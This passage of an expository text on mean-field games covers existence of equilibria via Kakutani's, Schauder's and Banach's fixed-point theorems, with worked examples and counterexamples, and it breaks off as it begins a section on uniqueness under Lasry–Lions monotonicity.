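The second note adds an interpretation of the system as the solution of a single optimal control problem. It works when F is the derivative of some function Φ of the population distribution. This means that moving a small mass ε of players from x to y changes Φ by about ε(F(y, μ) − F(x, μ)). Let G be the derivative of a function Ψ in the same sense. Now imagine one controller who chooses the velocity α_t(x) of the players at each place and time, and minimises

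∫_0^T [ ∫ ½|α_t(x)|² μ_t(x) dx + Φ(μ_t) ] dt + Ψ(μ_T),

where μ follows the Fokker–Planck equation with drift α. Cardaliaguet shows that a smooth minimiser with positive density gives a solution of the mean-field game system. The function u appears in the proof as the marginal cost, to the controller, of having a little more mass at x.

This imaginary controller does not minimise the players' average cost, as the planner in mean-field control does. On Pigou's two roads, where the first takes an hour and the second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, the corresponding function is

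Φ = (1 − x) + x²/2.

The derivative of Φ in x is x − 1, the difference between the two travel times, and Φ is smallest at the equilibrium, x = 1. The planner instead minimises (1 − x) + x². The same factor of one half appears whenever F is the population average of a symmetric pairwise cost φ(x, y) = φ(y, x). Then Φ is half the average of φ over all pairs of players, while the planner minimises the whole average.

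Such a Φ does not always exist. Suppose players choose where to live along a line, and the wind carries everyone's smoke to the east, so that a player's cost is the share of the population to the west of her. The harm between two players goes only one way, so F is not the derivative of any function of μ. The two equations still describe the equilibrium, but they don't come from a single controller's problem of this kind.

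## When does an equilibrium exist in discrete time?

Some mean-field games, such as the linear-quadratic example with s = 2, have no equilibrium. Existence theorems give conditions on the costs and movements that guarantee an equilibrium, usually without finding it. Most of these theorems rely on a fixed-point theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941.

### Kakutani's theorem

When two actions cost the same, a population flow has many best responses, so the best-response map sends a point to a set of points. Kakutani's theorem covers such maps. Let K be a non-empty set that is compact and convex (it contains the whole segment between any two of its points), and let Γ assign a subset Γ(x) of K to each x in K. Suppose that:

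- Γ(x) is non-empty and convex for every x;
- the graph of Γ is closed, meaning that if x_n → x and y_n → y, with y_n in Γ(x_n) for every n, then y is in Γ(x).

Then there is an x that belongs to Γ(x).

In the one-period stay-or-move game, K is the interval from 0 to 1, and x is the share of players who move. Everyone prefers to move if x is below 0.4 and to stay if it is above, so Γ(x) contains only 1 below 0.4 and only 0 above it. At 0.4 players are indifferent, so Γ(0.4) is the whole interval. The graph runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.4 and continues along the bottom, so it has to cross the diagonal, where x is in Γ(x). If Γ(0.4) contained only 0 and 1, the graph would jump over the diagonal, but the convexity condition rules this out.

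K also has to be compact. In the linear-quadratic example with s = 2, K is the whole line of possible means. A guess z produces the mean z + ½, so the map from guess to mean is continuous but has no fixed point. If the mean could not exceed 10, the map would send z to the smaller of z + ½ and 10, and 10 would be a fixed point.

### A complete proof for one-shot games

Lacker uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that a one-shot game has an equilibrium if the action set A is compact and the cost F(a, μ) is jointly continuous in a and μ. Here K is the set of all distributions on A, which is convex because a mixture of two distributions is again a distribution. K is also compact under weak convergence, where μ_n → μ means that the average of every continuous function under μ_n tends to its average under μ. Because A is compact, this is the same as convergence in the Wasserstein distance.

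Let Γ(μ) be the set of distributions that put all their mass on the actions with the lowest cost against μ. An equilibrium is then exactly a μ in Γ(μ). We still have to check the conditions of the theorem.

- Γ(μ) is not empty. A continuous function on a compact set has a minimum, so at least one action has the lowest cost, and the point mass on that action is in Γ(μ).
- Γ(μ) is convex. If two distributions put all their mass on the lowest-cost actions, so does any mixture of them.
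- The graph is closed. Suppose μ_n → μ and m_n → m, with m_n in Γ(μ_n). Then for every action b,

∫ F(a, μ_n) m_n(da) ≤ F(b, μ_n).

The right side tends to F(b, μ). The left side differs from ∫ F(a, μ) m(da) by

∫ [F(a, μ_n) − F(a, μ)] m_n(da) + [∫ F(a, μ) m_n(da) − ∫ F(a, μ) m(da)].

The first term tends to zero because F is continuous on a compact set, so F(a, μ_n) converges to F(a, μ) uniformly in a. The second tends to zero by the definition of weak convergence. In the limit, ∫ F(a, μ) m(da) ≤ F(b, μ) for every b, so m is in Γ(μ).

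The theorem now shows that an equilibrium exists. The cost doesn't have to be convex in the action, and several actions may tie for the lowest cost. But the proof doesn't show how to find an equilibrium or how many there are. For example, suppose a player who picks a has a cost of −a times the average pick. This game satisfies the conditions and has two equilibria.

A shorter argument works if F is the derivative of a continuous function Φ of the distribution, as on Pigou's two roads. Since K is compact, Φ has a minimum at some μ, so moving from μ toward any other distribution ν can't lower Φ. The rate of change of Φ in that direction, ∫ F(a, μ) ν(da) − ∫ F(a, μ) μ(da), is therefore never negative, which is the equilibrium inequality.

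### A cost that jumps

Without continuity in μ, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose action 0 always costs 0, while action 1 costs −1 if at most half the players choose it and +1 otherwise. If at most half choose action 1, everyone prefers it, so in equilibrium the share choosing it would have to be 1. If more than half choose it, everyone prefers action 0, so the share would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no equilibrium. There isn't even a close approximate equilibrium, because when a share q chooses action 1, the exploitability is 1 − q if q ≤ 1/2 and q if q > 1/2, so it is always at least 1/2.

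The closed-graph condition fails because the best response is 0 at every share slightly above one half but 1 at one half itself.

With 100 players, the same game does have an equilibrium, in which exactly 50 choose action 1. A player who switched from 0 to 1 would raise the share choosing 1 to 51%, and her loss would be 1 instead of 0. In a continuum, her switch would not change the share, so nothing deters her from switching.

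Doncel and colleagues give a similar example in continuous time. Everyone starts in state 1, and a player who uses action b moves to state 2 at rate 1. Using b costs −1 per unit of time while at most half the population is in state 2, and +1 once more than half is. Doing nothing costs 0. If everyone uses b forever, the share in state 2 passes one half at time ln 2, so each player does best to stop then. But if everyone stops at ln 2, the share stays at one half, so each player does best to keep using b forever.

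Now let action 1 in the one-shot game cost μ(1) − ½, where μ(1) is the share of players who choose it. The only equilibrium is a half-and-half split, at which both actions cost 0. A much steeper cost, such as 1000(μ(1) − ½) limited to the range from −1 to 1, has the same equilibrium. In this game, an equilibrium exists however steeply the cost rises, as long as the cost is continuous.

The example with the continuous cost also shows why existence theorems usually allow randomised policies. If everyone had to choose the same action with certainty, the share choosing action 1 would be either 0 or 1, and neither is an equilibrium.

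### Several periods

Doncel and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists for finitely many states, actions and periods if the costs and transition probabilities are continuous in the population distribution. Several earlier results for finite states assumed that a player's cost was strictly convex in her strategy, which excludes the ordinary case where the cost of randomising is the average of the costs of the actions.

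Doncel and colleagues warn that the set of best-response policies may not be convex, as Kakutani's theorem would require. Suppose a player either stays at home at no cost or goes to a shop, where she chooses between a good purchase that costs 0 and a bad one that costs 1. It is optimal to stay at home and plan the bad purchase, because she never reaches the shop. It is also optimal to go and make the good purchase. The average of these two policies is not optimal, because it goes to the shop half the time and makes the bad purchase on half of those visits, for an expected cost of ¼.

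The remedy is to average what players do instead of what they plan. Let τ_t(x, a) be the probability that a player is in state x at time t and takes action a. Against a fixed flow (μ_t), the possible τ are those that satisfy

τ_t(x, a) ≥ 0,  Σ_a τ_0(x, a) = μ_0(x),

Σ_a τ_{t+1}(y, a) = Σ_x Σ_a τ_t(x, a) p(y | x, a, μ_t).

These constraints and the player's expected cost are linear in τ, so her problem is a linear programme, and its solutions form a non-empty, convex and compact set. In the example, mixing the two solutions sends half the players to the shop, where they all make the good purchase.

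Let K be the set of flows that start from μ_0, and let Γ(μ) be the set of state flows that the optimal τ produce. Γ(μ) is convex because a state flow is a linear function of τ. To see that the graph of Γ is closed, take flows μ^n → μ and a best response π^n to each μ^n. Policies are lists of probabilities, so a subsequence of the π^n converges to some policy π. The cost J is continuous because it is a finite sum of products of policy probabilities, transition probabilities and costs. Taking limits in J(π^n; μ^n) ≤ J(π′; μ^n) therefore gives J(π; μ) ≤ J(π′; μ) for every alternative π′. Along the same subsequence, the state flows that the π^n produce converge to the one that π produces against μ.

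By Kakutani's theorem, there is a flow μ in Γ(μ) and an optimal τ that produces it. The policy π_t(a | x) = τ_t(x, a)/μ_t(x), chosen arbitrarily where μ_t(x) = 0, then satisfies both optimality and consistency.

The result extends to discounted games that never end, because the distant future hardly affects the total cost. If β = 0.9 and the cost per period never exceeds 1, everything after time 100 adds less than 0.0003. The epidemic that starts with 1% infected therefore has an equilibrium, since the chance of infection equals the infected share and varies continuously with it. For the result to apply to a model of parking, the chance of finding a place must not drop from 1 to 0 as soon as demand exceeds supply. If places go at random to the drivers looking for one, each driver's chance is the smaller of 1 and the number of places per driver, which is continuous.

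### Infinite state spaces

If a player's state is a position on a line or a level of wealth, the set of population distributions is no longer compact. A crowd that stands at kilometre 1, then 2, then 3 and so on never approaches any distribution. For discounted costs, Saldi and colleagues deal with this by means of a function w(x), such as 1 + x², that is at least 1 and grows without limit as x leaves every bounded region. In simplified form, their conditions are:

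- the action set is compact, and costs and transitions are continuous in the state, the action and the distribution;
- whatever the action and the distribution, the expected value of w after one step is at most αw(x), and the average of w in the starting population is a finite number M;
- the cost at time t is at most Rγ^t w(x), for some constants R and γ ≥ 1;
- αβγ is less than 1.

By the second condition, the average of w at time t is at most α^t M, so at most a fraction α^t M/L of the players are in states where w exceeds L. This prevents any noticeable fraction of players from escaping to infinity in a fixed time, and makes the set of possible distributions at each time compact. The last two conditions keep the total cost finite, because the expected discounted cost at time t is at most R(αβγ)^t w(x).

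Suppose a player moves along a line by a step of her choice between −1 and 1, plus a normal random step with variance 1. Her cost is a bounded, continuous measure of crowding, and β = 0.9. With w = 1 + x², the smallest possible α is about 3.41, so αβ is about 3.07, well above 1. But with w = 1000 + x², α is about 1.033 and αβ is about 0.93. One w with αβ below 1 is enough, so this game has an equilibrium.

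The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to sequences of state-action distributions. A sequence τ′ belongs to Γ(τ) if its distribution of states at each time t + 1 is the one that τ produces in one step from time t, and if it puts all its mass on actions that are optimal against the state flow of τ. The first condition fixes the state distributions and the second restricts which actions are used in each state, so mixtures of sequences in Γ(τ) satisfy both and Γ(τ) is convex. A sequence in Γ(τ) need not describe how a player could move over time, but a fixed point, where τ′ = τ, does.

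For the graph to be closed, the value function must vary continuously with the flow. Because αβγ < 1, each step of the backward recursion brings any two candidate value functions closer together. A finite number of steps from any starting guess therefore gives a good approximation to the value function, and each step is continuous.

Więcek extends the theorem to several populations and to games in which costs and transitions depend on the joint distribution of states and actions. The actions available to a player may also depend on her state.

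### Stationary equilibria

In a game with finitely many states, every time-independent policy leaves at least one distribution unchanged. Such a game has a stationary equilibrium for discounted costs if the costs and transitions are continuous. With infinitely many states, there may be no unchanged distribution. For example, if a player's state is her age and nobody dies, everyone keeps getting older under every policy, so the distribution of ages always changes.

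Więcek's theorem on stationary equilibria therefore has stronger conditions than his theorem on time-varying ones. The expected value of w must not increase whatever action a player takes, even one that no sensible player would choose. This rules out ever-increasing ages. The probability of landing in any given set of states must also vary continuously with the state, the action and the distribution. A player who moves to exactly x + a violates this condition, because the probability that she lands exactly on x is 0 for every nonzero a but 1 when a = 0. Adding normally distributed noise to her movement removes this jump. Więcek says the most general earlier result for a single population was that of Jovanovic and Rosenthal, who assumed a compact state space.

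An existence theorem may guarantee only an uninteresting equilibrium. The epidemic model has a stationary equilibrium with 25% infected and another in which nobody is infected and everyone socialises. The theorem would be true even if the second were the only one.

### Average costs

Existence is harder to prove with long-run average costs because they can jump even when all the transition probabilities are continuous. Suppose a bad district costs 1 per period and a good one costs 0, and a player in the bad district moves to the good one with probability δ each period and then stays there. Her average cost is 0 for every positive δ, because she eventually escapes, but 1 when δ = 0. Her discounted cost with β = 0.9 changes only from 9.91 at δ = 0.001 to 10 at δ = 0. If δ depends on the population distribution, the jump in the average cost can break the closed-graph condition.

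Saldi (2019), in *Discrete-time average-cost mean-field games on Polish spaces*, excludes this with a condition called minorization. In every period, with a fixed probability ε > 0, a player's next state must be drawn from a fixed distribution, whatever her state, her action and the population. Two players in different states then have different prospects only until the next such draw, so the backward recursion behaves as if the game were discounted with β = 1 − ε. The solution satisfies the equation with the constant ρ that Gomes and colleagues used for stationary games, and it varies continuously with the population's distribution.

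Saldi also assumes a bounded, continuous cost, a compact action set and continuous transitions. On an infinite state space, he adds a drift condition, under which players tend to move back from distant states. A stationary equilibrium exists under these assumptions.

The epidemic satisfies minorization if nobody's chance of infection ever exceeds 0.9. Everyone, healthy or infected, is then healthy in the next period with probability at least 0.1, so ε = 0.1 works. The stay-or-move game does not satisfy minorization, because a player who stays at L and one who stays at R never reach the same state. That game still has a half-and-half equilibrium with average costs, so minorization is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to exist.

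Biswas (2018), in *Mean Field Games with Ergodic Cost for Discrete Time Markov Processes*, requires the common part of the transitions only for players in a compact central region, along with a pull toward that region from outside. Every time-independent policy then leaves exactly one distribution unchanged. But the transitions can't depend on the population, so his theorem doesn't cover the epidemic. He also assumes that the set of policies is compact in a suitable metric, and that the unchanged distribution varies continuously with the policy. Biswas considers the compactness assumption natural, while Saldi thinks Biswas's regularity conditions are too strong to hold under reasonable assumptions. The disagreement matters mainly for uncountable state spaces. When the states are countable, convergence of policies can mean convergence in each state, and the continuity follows from Biswas's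 stability condition.

### Players who differ

The one-shot proof needs little change if players have different types, such as cars and lorries. The unknown becomes the joint distribution of types and actions, with the share of each type fixed. Lacker also lets the set of available actions depend on the type. This set must then vary continuously with the type, so that the lowest achievable cost does too.

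Networks are more difficult, because each player may respond to a different part of the population. Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, model traders who sell off a portfolio and whose prices depend on what the traders connected to them do. They describe the network by a graphon, a symmetric function G(u, v) between 0 and 1 that gives the strength of the connection between the players labelled u and v, and that arises as a limit of large, dense networks. At time t, player u responds to her own weighted average

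Z_t^u = ∫ G(u, v) Σ_x φ(x, π_t^v(x)) μ_t^v(x) dv,

where v runs over the labels from 0 to 1. The policy π^v and the state distribution μ^v belong to the player labelled v, and φ(x, a) is the contribution of someone in state x who takes action a, such as the amount she sells. In equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to her own path of averages, and the policies of all the players together produce those averages. If G is constant and the players are otherwise alike, everyone responds to the same average, as in an ordinary mean-field game.

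Amini and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and periods and actions from an interval, an equilibrium in deterministic policies exists if each player's cost is sufficiently convex in her action. Convexity is needed because nobody randomises, so each player needs a unique best action. Suppose there are S states and T periods, no cost exceeds C in absolute value, and C_P bounds the second derivatives of the transition probabilities with respect to the action. The second derivative of the cost with respect to the action must then exceed C_P·C·S·T. Otherwise, the effect of an action on future costs could create a second minimum.

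This condition can be very restrictive. If the cost of an action is κa²/2 plus a term that does not depend on a, a larger κ makes the cost more convex but also raises C. For actions between −1 and 1, no κ meets the condition unless C_P·S·T is below 2. With 5 states and 10 periods, C_P must be below 0.04, so the transition probabilities must be almost linear in the action.

Because the players also respond to one another's current actions, a change in the averages changes the actions, which change the averages again. The theorem assumes that each round of this feedback is smaller than the last. Players with nearby labels must also have similar connections, costs and starting distributions. This continuity helps make up for the lack of compactness in a family of distributions with one member for every label. The proof uses Schauder's theorem, which says that a continuous, single-valued map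 from a closed convex set into a compact part of itself has a fixed point. According to Amini and colleagues, earlier work had proved existence for finitely many actions, assuming that small changes in the labels or the averages cause at most proportional changes in the network and the transitions.

The condition on labels excludes a network of two separate communities, because the connections change abruptly at the boundary between them. But if the members of each community are otherwise alike, there are only two kinds of player, and Więcek's theorem for several populations applies. It allows randomised policies, so it requires neither the convexity condition nor the limit on feedback.

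## When does an equilibrium exist in continuous time?

In continuous time, an equilibrium is again a population flow μ with Ψ(μ) = μ, where Ψ(μ) is the flow that results when every player responds optimally to a guessed flow μ. Lasry and Lions used compactness to show that such flows exist, as in the discrete-time proofs. Huang, Malhamé and Caines instead looked for conditions under which Ψ brings any two guesses closer together.

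### Guesses from a compact set

The compactness argument uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem, the counterpart of Kakutani's for single-valued maps. The theorem requires a non-empty, closed and convex set K of guesses, and Ψ must map K continuously into a compact subset of K.

Cardaliaguet applies it to the standard game, in which players move by dX = α dt + √2 dB and pay ½|α|² + F per unit of time and G at the end. His theorem has four hypotheses:

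- |F| and |G| never exceed a constant C₀;
- F and G change by at most C₀ times the distance when the player moves, and by at most C₀ times the Wasserstein distance when the population changes;
- the second derivatives of G in x are bounded and do not vary abruptly, uniformly over all populations;
- μ_0 has a smooth density and a finite average of |x|².

C₀ can be arbitrarily large, so the crowd can affect costs as strongly as one likes. But the second hypothesis excludes a cost equal to the density at the player's own position, because that density can change greatly when players move only slightly. If a crowd spread evenly along a road is squeezed into every other millimetre, the average player moves half a millimetre, yet the density doubles at some points and falls to zero at others. A cost that averages the density over a neighbourhood, with weights that fall off smoothly, satisfies the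 hypothesis. For costs that depend on the density at a point, Cardaliaguet mentions another method, minimising the function whose derivatives are F and G.

For K he takes the flows that satisfy, for some constant C₁ and all times s and t,

d(μ_s, μ_t) ≤ C₁√|t − s| and ∫ |x|² μ_t(dx) ≤ C₁,

where d is the Wasserstein distance. Mixtures of two such flows satisfy both bounds, so K is convex. It is also compact, because the second bound stops players from escaping to infinity and the first stops flows from oscillating faster and faster.

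For each flow (μ_t) in K, the Hopf–Cole transform w = e^{−u/2} makes the backward equation linear. The first bound on K ensures that F(x, μ_t) is regular in time, so the backward equation has exactly one smooth solution by the theory of the heat equation.

The slope of u is bounded by a constant that does not depend on the guess. Two players who start a distance h apart, choose the same velocities and are subject to the same noise stay h apart. Their costs differ by at most C₀h per unit of time and C₀h at the end, so u changes by at most (1 + T)C₀h over a distance h. The best velocity, −Du, therefore never exceeds B = (1 + T)C₀ in magnitude.

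This controls the forward equation. On a line, a player with speed at most B moves by at most Bh + √(2h) on average in time h, and the average of x² never exceeds 3(M + B²T² + 2T), where M is its value at time 0. If C₀ = T = M = 1, the speed limit is 2, the distance between μ_t and μ_{t+h} is at most 3.42√h, and the average of x² is at most 21, so Ψ maps K into itself when C₁ = 21.

It remains to show that Ψ is continuous. If two flows are within δ of each other at every time, the cost of any control changes by at most (1 + T)C₀δ from one to the other, so the value functions differ by no more than that. But players respond to the slope of u, and close functions can have very different slopes. For example, sin(nx)/n approaches zero as n grows while its slope keeps swinging between −1 and 1. Here the noise helps. Along a sequence of guesses μ^n → μ, the value functions satisfy

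−∂_t u^n − Δu^n = F(x, μ^n_t) − ½|Du^n|²,

and the right side is bounded. A standard estimate for the heat equation then limits how abruptly Du^n can vary, with the same limit for every n, and this forces Du^n to converge to Du on bounded regions. Any limit of the new flows solves the Fokker–Planck equation with velocity −Du. That equation has only one solution, so Ψ(μ^n) → Ψ(μ), and Schauder's theorem gives an equilibrium.

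### Guesses that draw closer together

Banach's theorem needs no compact set. If Ψ maps a complete metric space to itself and multiplies every distance by at most a factor q < 1, then Ψ has exactly one fixed point, and applying Ψ repeatedly from any starting point converges to it.

Huang and colleagues apply this to the composition of their two maps, from flows to feedback laws and from feedback laws back to flows. A flow on its own has too little structure for their argument, so they work with the distribution m of the players' whole paths. The distance D between two such distributions is the average, under the best pairing of paths, of the greatest gap between paired paths, where any gap above 1 counts as 1. Their Theorem 10 uses two constants:

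- c₁ bounds the effect of the crowd on the rules: if the players expect m instead of m̃, their feedback laws change by at most c₁D(m, m̃) at any time and place;
- c₂ bounds the effect of the rules on the crowd: if the feedback laws change by at most ε everywhere, the resulting distribution of paths changes by at most c₂ε.

If c₁c₂ < 1, there is exactly one equilibrium. The paper proves that c₂ exists under its general assumptions, which include bounded costs and drifts and a unique best action. It assumes that c₁ exists, a condition it calls feedback regularity.

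The condition amounts to weak coupling between players, and c₁ would be zero if they ignored one another. Huang and colleagues check a model in which the crowd enters a player's drift with coefficient p and her target with coefficient q. There c₁ is at most a constant times |p| + |q|, so the condition holds when both coefficients are small enough. They consider such estimates much harder for general nonlinear models. Long games also make the condition harder to verify, because the proof bounds c₂ with Gronwall's lemma, which allows small differences to grow exponentially over time. *Notes on the course on MFG*, which accompanies Cardaliaguet's lectures, describes the smallness conditions for Banach's theorem as "seldom met in practice".

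In the linear-quadratic example, where each player wants to finish near s times the final mean, one can compute both constants if the final mean alone represents the crowd. Let c = T = 1. The best response to a guessed mean z is to move at velocity −(x − sz)/(2 − t). Changing z by δ changes this velocity by at most |s|δ, so c₁ = |s|. Changing every velocity by at most ε moves the final mean by at most ε ln 2, so c₂ ≈ 0.69. So c₁c₂ < 1 when |s| is below about 1.44.

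The round trip maps a guess z to the mean (m_0 + sz)/2. Its slope is s/2, so it is a contraction whenever |s| < 2. The condition on c₁c₂ is stricter because c₁ uses the largest change in velocity at any time in the game, and the change reaches |s|δ only at the end.

For a general horizon T, still with c = 1, the slope is sT/(1 + T). When T = 0.1, the map contracts for |s| below 11, because players have little time to respond to a wrong guess. When T = 10, it contracts only for |s| below 1.1.

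An equilibrium can exist without contraction. With s = −3 and m_0 = 1, the equilibrium mean is 0.2, but repeated guessing starting from 0 gives 0.5, −0.25, 0.875 and so on, with the error growing by half each time.

### A game with no equilibrium

At s = 2 the slope is exactly 1, so every guess is off by m_0/2. The game therefore has no equilibrium unless m_0 = 0, in which case every guess is right and there are infinitely many equilibria.

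Lacker (2014) gives this counterexample for a general horizon T in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems*. The critical value is s = 1 + 1/T, which is 11 when T = 0.1 and 1.1 when T = 10, so in a long game a slight tendency to overshoot the crowd is enough to prevent an equilibrium from existing.

Cardaliaguet's theorem does not apply because the final cost ½(x − 2m_T)² is unbounded. As the guessed m_T moves away from 0, so does the players' target 2m_T. Their velocities therefore have no common bound, and no constant C₁ keeps the new flows in K.

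Lacker's existence theorem replaces boundedness with a condition on growth rates. The cost of an action must grow faster with the action's size than the position costs grow with the player's or the crowd's distance from the origin. If moving at speed α costs ½α², the position costs must grow more slowly than the square of the distance. In the counterexample both kinds of cost are quadratic, so a crowd ten times as far away draws players about ten times as far.

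An equilibrium does exist if the penalty for missing the target by a distance d is instead ½d² up to d = 10 and 10d − 50 beyond. Without noise, and with all players starting at 1, everybody moves at speed 10 and finishes at 11, which is 11 short of the target of 22. If the penalty became linear at K instead of 10, they would finish at 1 + K, so the position of this equilibrium depends entirely on where the modeller makes the penalty linear.

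The course notes also mention Schaefer's theorem, which replaces the compact set by a bound on solutions. If Ψ is continuous and compact, and the points that satisfy z = λΨ(z) for some λ between 0 and 1 form a bounded set, then Ψ has a fixed point. In the example these points are

z = λm_0/(2 − λs).

They stay bounded for every s below 2, including s = −3, where Banach's theorem does not apply. At s = 2 and m_0 = 1, they are 4.5 for λ = 0.9 and 49.5 for λ = 0.99, and grow without limit as λ approaches 1.

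### Following one player's path

Quadratic costs are common in applications, and Carmona and Delarue (2012), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games*, allow them by relying on convexity. Instead of computing u everywhere, they follow a player's position X and her marginal cost Y, which is the slope Du at her current position. In the standard game these satisfy

dX = −Y dt + √2 dB, with X_0 given,

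dY = −D_xF(X, μ_t) dt + Z dB, with Y_T = D_xG(X_T, μ_T),

where μ_t is the distribution of X_t itself. This is a forward-backward stochastic differential equation of McKean–Vlasov type. The equations fix Y at time T, but the player has to know Y at time t from the shocks so far. The extra unknown Z makes this possible by describing how Y reacts to each new shock.

In the linear-quadratic example F = 0, so Y has no drift and is simply the player's current forecast of c(X_T − s·m_T). Its average over all players stays at c(1 − s)m_T throughout, and since everyone moves at velocity −Y,

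m_T = m_0 − cT(1 − s)m_T.

This gives the equilibrium found earlier.

Carmona and Delarue assume that the drift is linear in the position and the action, and that costs are convex in both together and strongly convex in the action. The noise may be zero. Under these assumptions, the cost of any control β exceeds that of the optimal control α̂ by at least a constant times the expected value of ∫|β_t − α̂_t|² dt. A small change in the expected crowd changes all costs only slightly, so the best response also changes only slightly, and Ψ is continuous. Schauder's theorem then gives an equilibrium if D_xF and D_xG are bounded. If they are not, Carmona and Delarue solve a sequence of games with bounded derivatives and take a limit.

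The limit exists only if the average position stays bounded along the sequence. Carmona and Delarue ensure this with a condition called weak mean reversion. If a player stands at 0 and the whole crowd is at a distant point, her pull toward the crowd must not grow with the distance. In the linear-quadratic example the pull is cs times the distance, so the condition requires s ≤ 0, though they point out that s ≤ 1 is enough for linear-quadratic games.

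| s | Final mean in equilibrium (c = T = m_0 = 1) | Banach's theorem (s between −2 and 2) | Schaefer's theorem (s below 2) | Weak mean reversion (s at most 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| −1 | 0.33 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | yes | yes | no |
| 1.5 | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | none | no | no | no |
| 3 | −1 | no | no | no |

An equilibrium exists in the last row although none of the three theorems applies. The players start at 1, aim for −3 and get halfway there.

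### When no single action is best

The arguments so far work only if each flow has exactly one best response, but a flow may have several or none. Suppose a machine starts at 0, can only run left or right at speed 1, and incurs a cost of x² per unit of time at position x. By reversing often enough, it can bring its total cost arbitrarily close to zero. But the cost is never zero, because the machine can't stand still, so no control is optimal.

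The remedy is a relaxed control, which assigns to each moment a probability distribution over actions instead of one action. The player then moves at the average of the velocities and incurs the average of the costs. Putting probability one half on left and one half on right keeps the machine at 0 with zero cost. With relaxed controls, a sequence of ever faster reversals has a limit, which gives the compactness that ordinary controls lack.

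Lacker solves for the joint distribution of a player's relaxed control and her path. Her expected cost is linear in this distribution, as it was in the state-action probabilities τ of the discrete-time game. The best responses to a flow therefore form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium in relaxed controls. This result holds even when actions tie, when there is no noise, or when players control how noisy their movement is.

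To get back to ordinary controls, Lacker assumes that for any mixture of actions there is a single action with the same drift and noise and no higher cost. The machine fails this condition, but would satisfy it if it could also stand still at no cost. He then uses a "mimicking theorem" of Brunick and Shreve, by which the population keeps the same distribution at every time if each player adopts the average drift and noise of all the players at the same time and place. Under the assumption, a single action can produce that average at no higher cost. The flow stays the same, so it is still an equilibrium, and the new policy depends only on the time and the player's position. Lacker acknowledges that theorems of this kind give little insight into how to compute an equilibrium.

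### Shocks that hit everyone

Common noise adds a second random term to each player's movement:

dX = α dt + σ dW + σ⁰ dW⁰.

Each player has her own W, but W⁰ is the same for all. The players' own shocks still average out, but the common shocks do not, so the population flow is now random, and μ_t is the conditional distribution of a player's position given the path of W⁰ up to time t.

In the linear-quadratic example the players can still handle this easily. At time t they forecast the final mean as

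m_t / (1 + c(1 − s)(T − t)),

where m_t is the current mean. Let c = T = m_0 = 1 and s = 1/2. If no common shock has occurred by time 1/2, the mean is 0.833 and the forecast is 0.667. If a gust has carried everybody 0.3 further, the forecast is 0.907, and each player's target moves from 0.333 to 0.453. The players need to watch the mean, whereas without common noise they could compute the target before the game began.

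In general, a guess now has to specify one flow for each possible path of W⁰, and the set of such guesses is no longer compact. For example, suppose the whole crowd goes left after time 1 if the nth decimal of W⁰ at time 1 is even, and right if it is odd. For every n, the common noise determines the direction. But as n grows, the digit has less and less to do with any visible feature of W⁰, and in the limit the direction behaves like a fair coin toss independent of W⁰, so the limit of these guesses is not a function of the common noise.

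Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games with common noise*, therefore accept such limits as equilibria. In a weak equilibrium, the flow may depend on extra randomness that all players share, whereas in a strong equilibrium it depends only on W⁰. Weak equilibria exist under general assumptions. One can prove this by replacing the common noise with an approximation that takes finitely many values. A guess is then a finite list of flows, which restores compactness, so an equilibrium exists. Finer approximations lead to a weak equilibrium in the limit.

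*Mean field games with common noise and degenerate idiosyncratic noise* (2022) applies a similar procedure to the equations of Lasry and Lions, and allows the players' own noise to vanish in places. It notes that earlier proofs of strong solutions assumed monotone costs from the start.

Strong equilibria are easier to find when only relative positions matter, as in the linear-quadratic example with s = 1. A gust that moves everyone by the same amount then changes nobody's cost. One can therefore build a strong equilibrium by taking an equilibrium without common noise, adding σ⁰W⁰ to every position and letting each player act as if the gusts had not happened. *Translation invariant mean field games with common noise* (2014) proves this, along with a converse for weak equilibria.

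### Existence results from 2026

Schauder's theorem is still the main tool, and recent work extends it to games in which Ψ is harder to control. *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty* (Delarue and Lavigne, 2026) studies players who distrust their own probabilities. Each plays against an imaginary opponent called Nature, who can make bad outcomes more likely but incurs a penalty that grows with the distortion, as measured by its entropy. For example, if a player's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the penalty is 1 per unit of entropy, Nature raises the probability of the bad outcome to 0.73.

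In Delarue and Lavigne's definition of equilibrium, the distorted probabilities also apply to the crowd, so in this example everyone would act as if 73% of the population had the bad outcome. If the crowd kept the original probabilities, players would be pessimistic about themselves but not about others like them. The existence proof assumes linear movement and suitable convexity. The new difficulty is proving continuity, because a small change in the crowd also changes Nature's choice. Delarue and Lavigne bound the change in Nature's choice in terms of entropy, then use Pinsker's inequality, by which two distributions with small relative entropy assign nearly the same probability to every event.

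Graber and Rosengartner (2026), in *Ergodic Mean Field Games of Controls with State Constraints*, consider players who must never leave a bounded region and who minimise their long-run average cost, which depends on the joint distribution of everyone's positions and velocities. If the players don't interact, one can solve the problem for a corridor from 0 to π in which moving at speed α costs ½α². The best velocity is 2 cot x, the density of players is (2/π) sin² x, and the average cost is 2. A player 0.1 away from a wall moves away from it at a speed of about 20, and this speed grows without limit as the distance to the wall shrinks.

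Cardaliaguet's bound on velocities is therefore unavailable, and the value function is infinite at the walls. Graber and Rosengartner apply Schauder's theorem to a set of probability distributions instead of a set of value functions. Compactness comes from tightness, meaning that all the distributions in the set keep nearly all their mass within one common bounded region. Their proof requires a monotone interaction and a Hamiltonian that grows at most quadratically, but the interaction doesn't have to be weak.

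## When is there only one equilibrium?

A player who knows the costs and the starting distribution can work out what the crowd will do if the game has only one equilibrium, but not if it has two, because either forecast comes true when everyone believes it. For example, suppose each player picks a number a, either 0 or 1, and has a cost of −a times the average pick. Everyone picking 0 and everyone picking 1 are then both equilibria. Most uniqueness theorems exclude such cases by requiring the costs to be monotone, in one of several senses.

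### When players avoid crowds

Lasry and Lions introduced the most widely used condition. A cost F is Lasry–Lions monotone if

∫ (F(x, μ) − F(x, ν)) (μ − ν)(dx) ≥ 0 for all distributions μ and ν.

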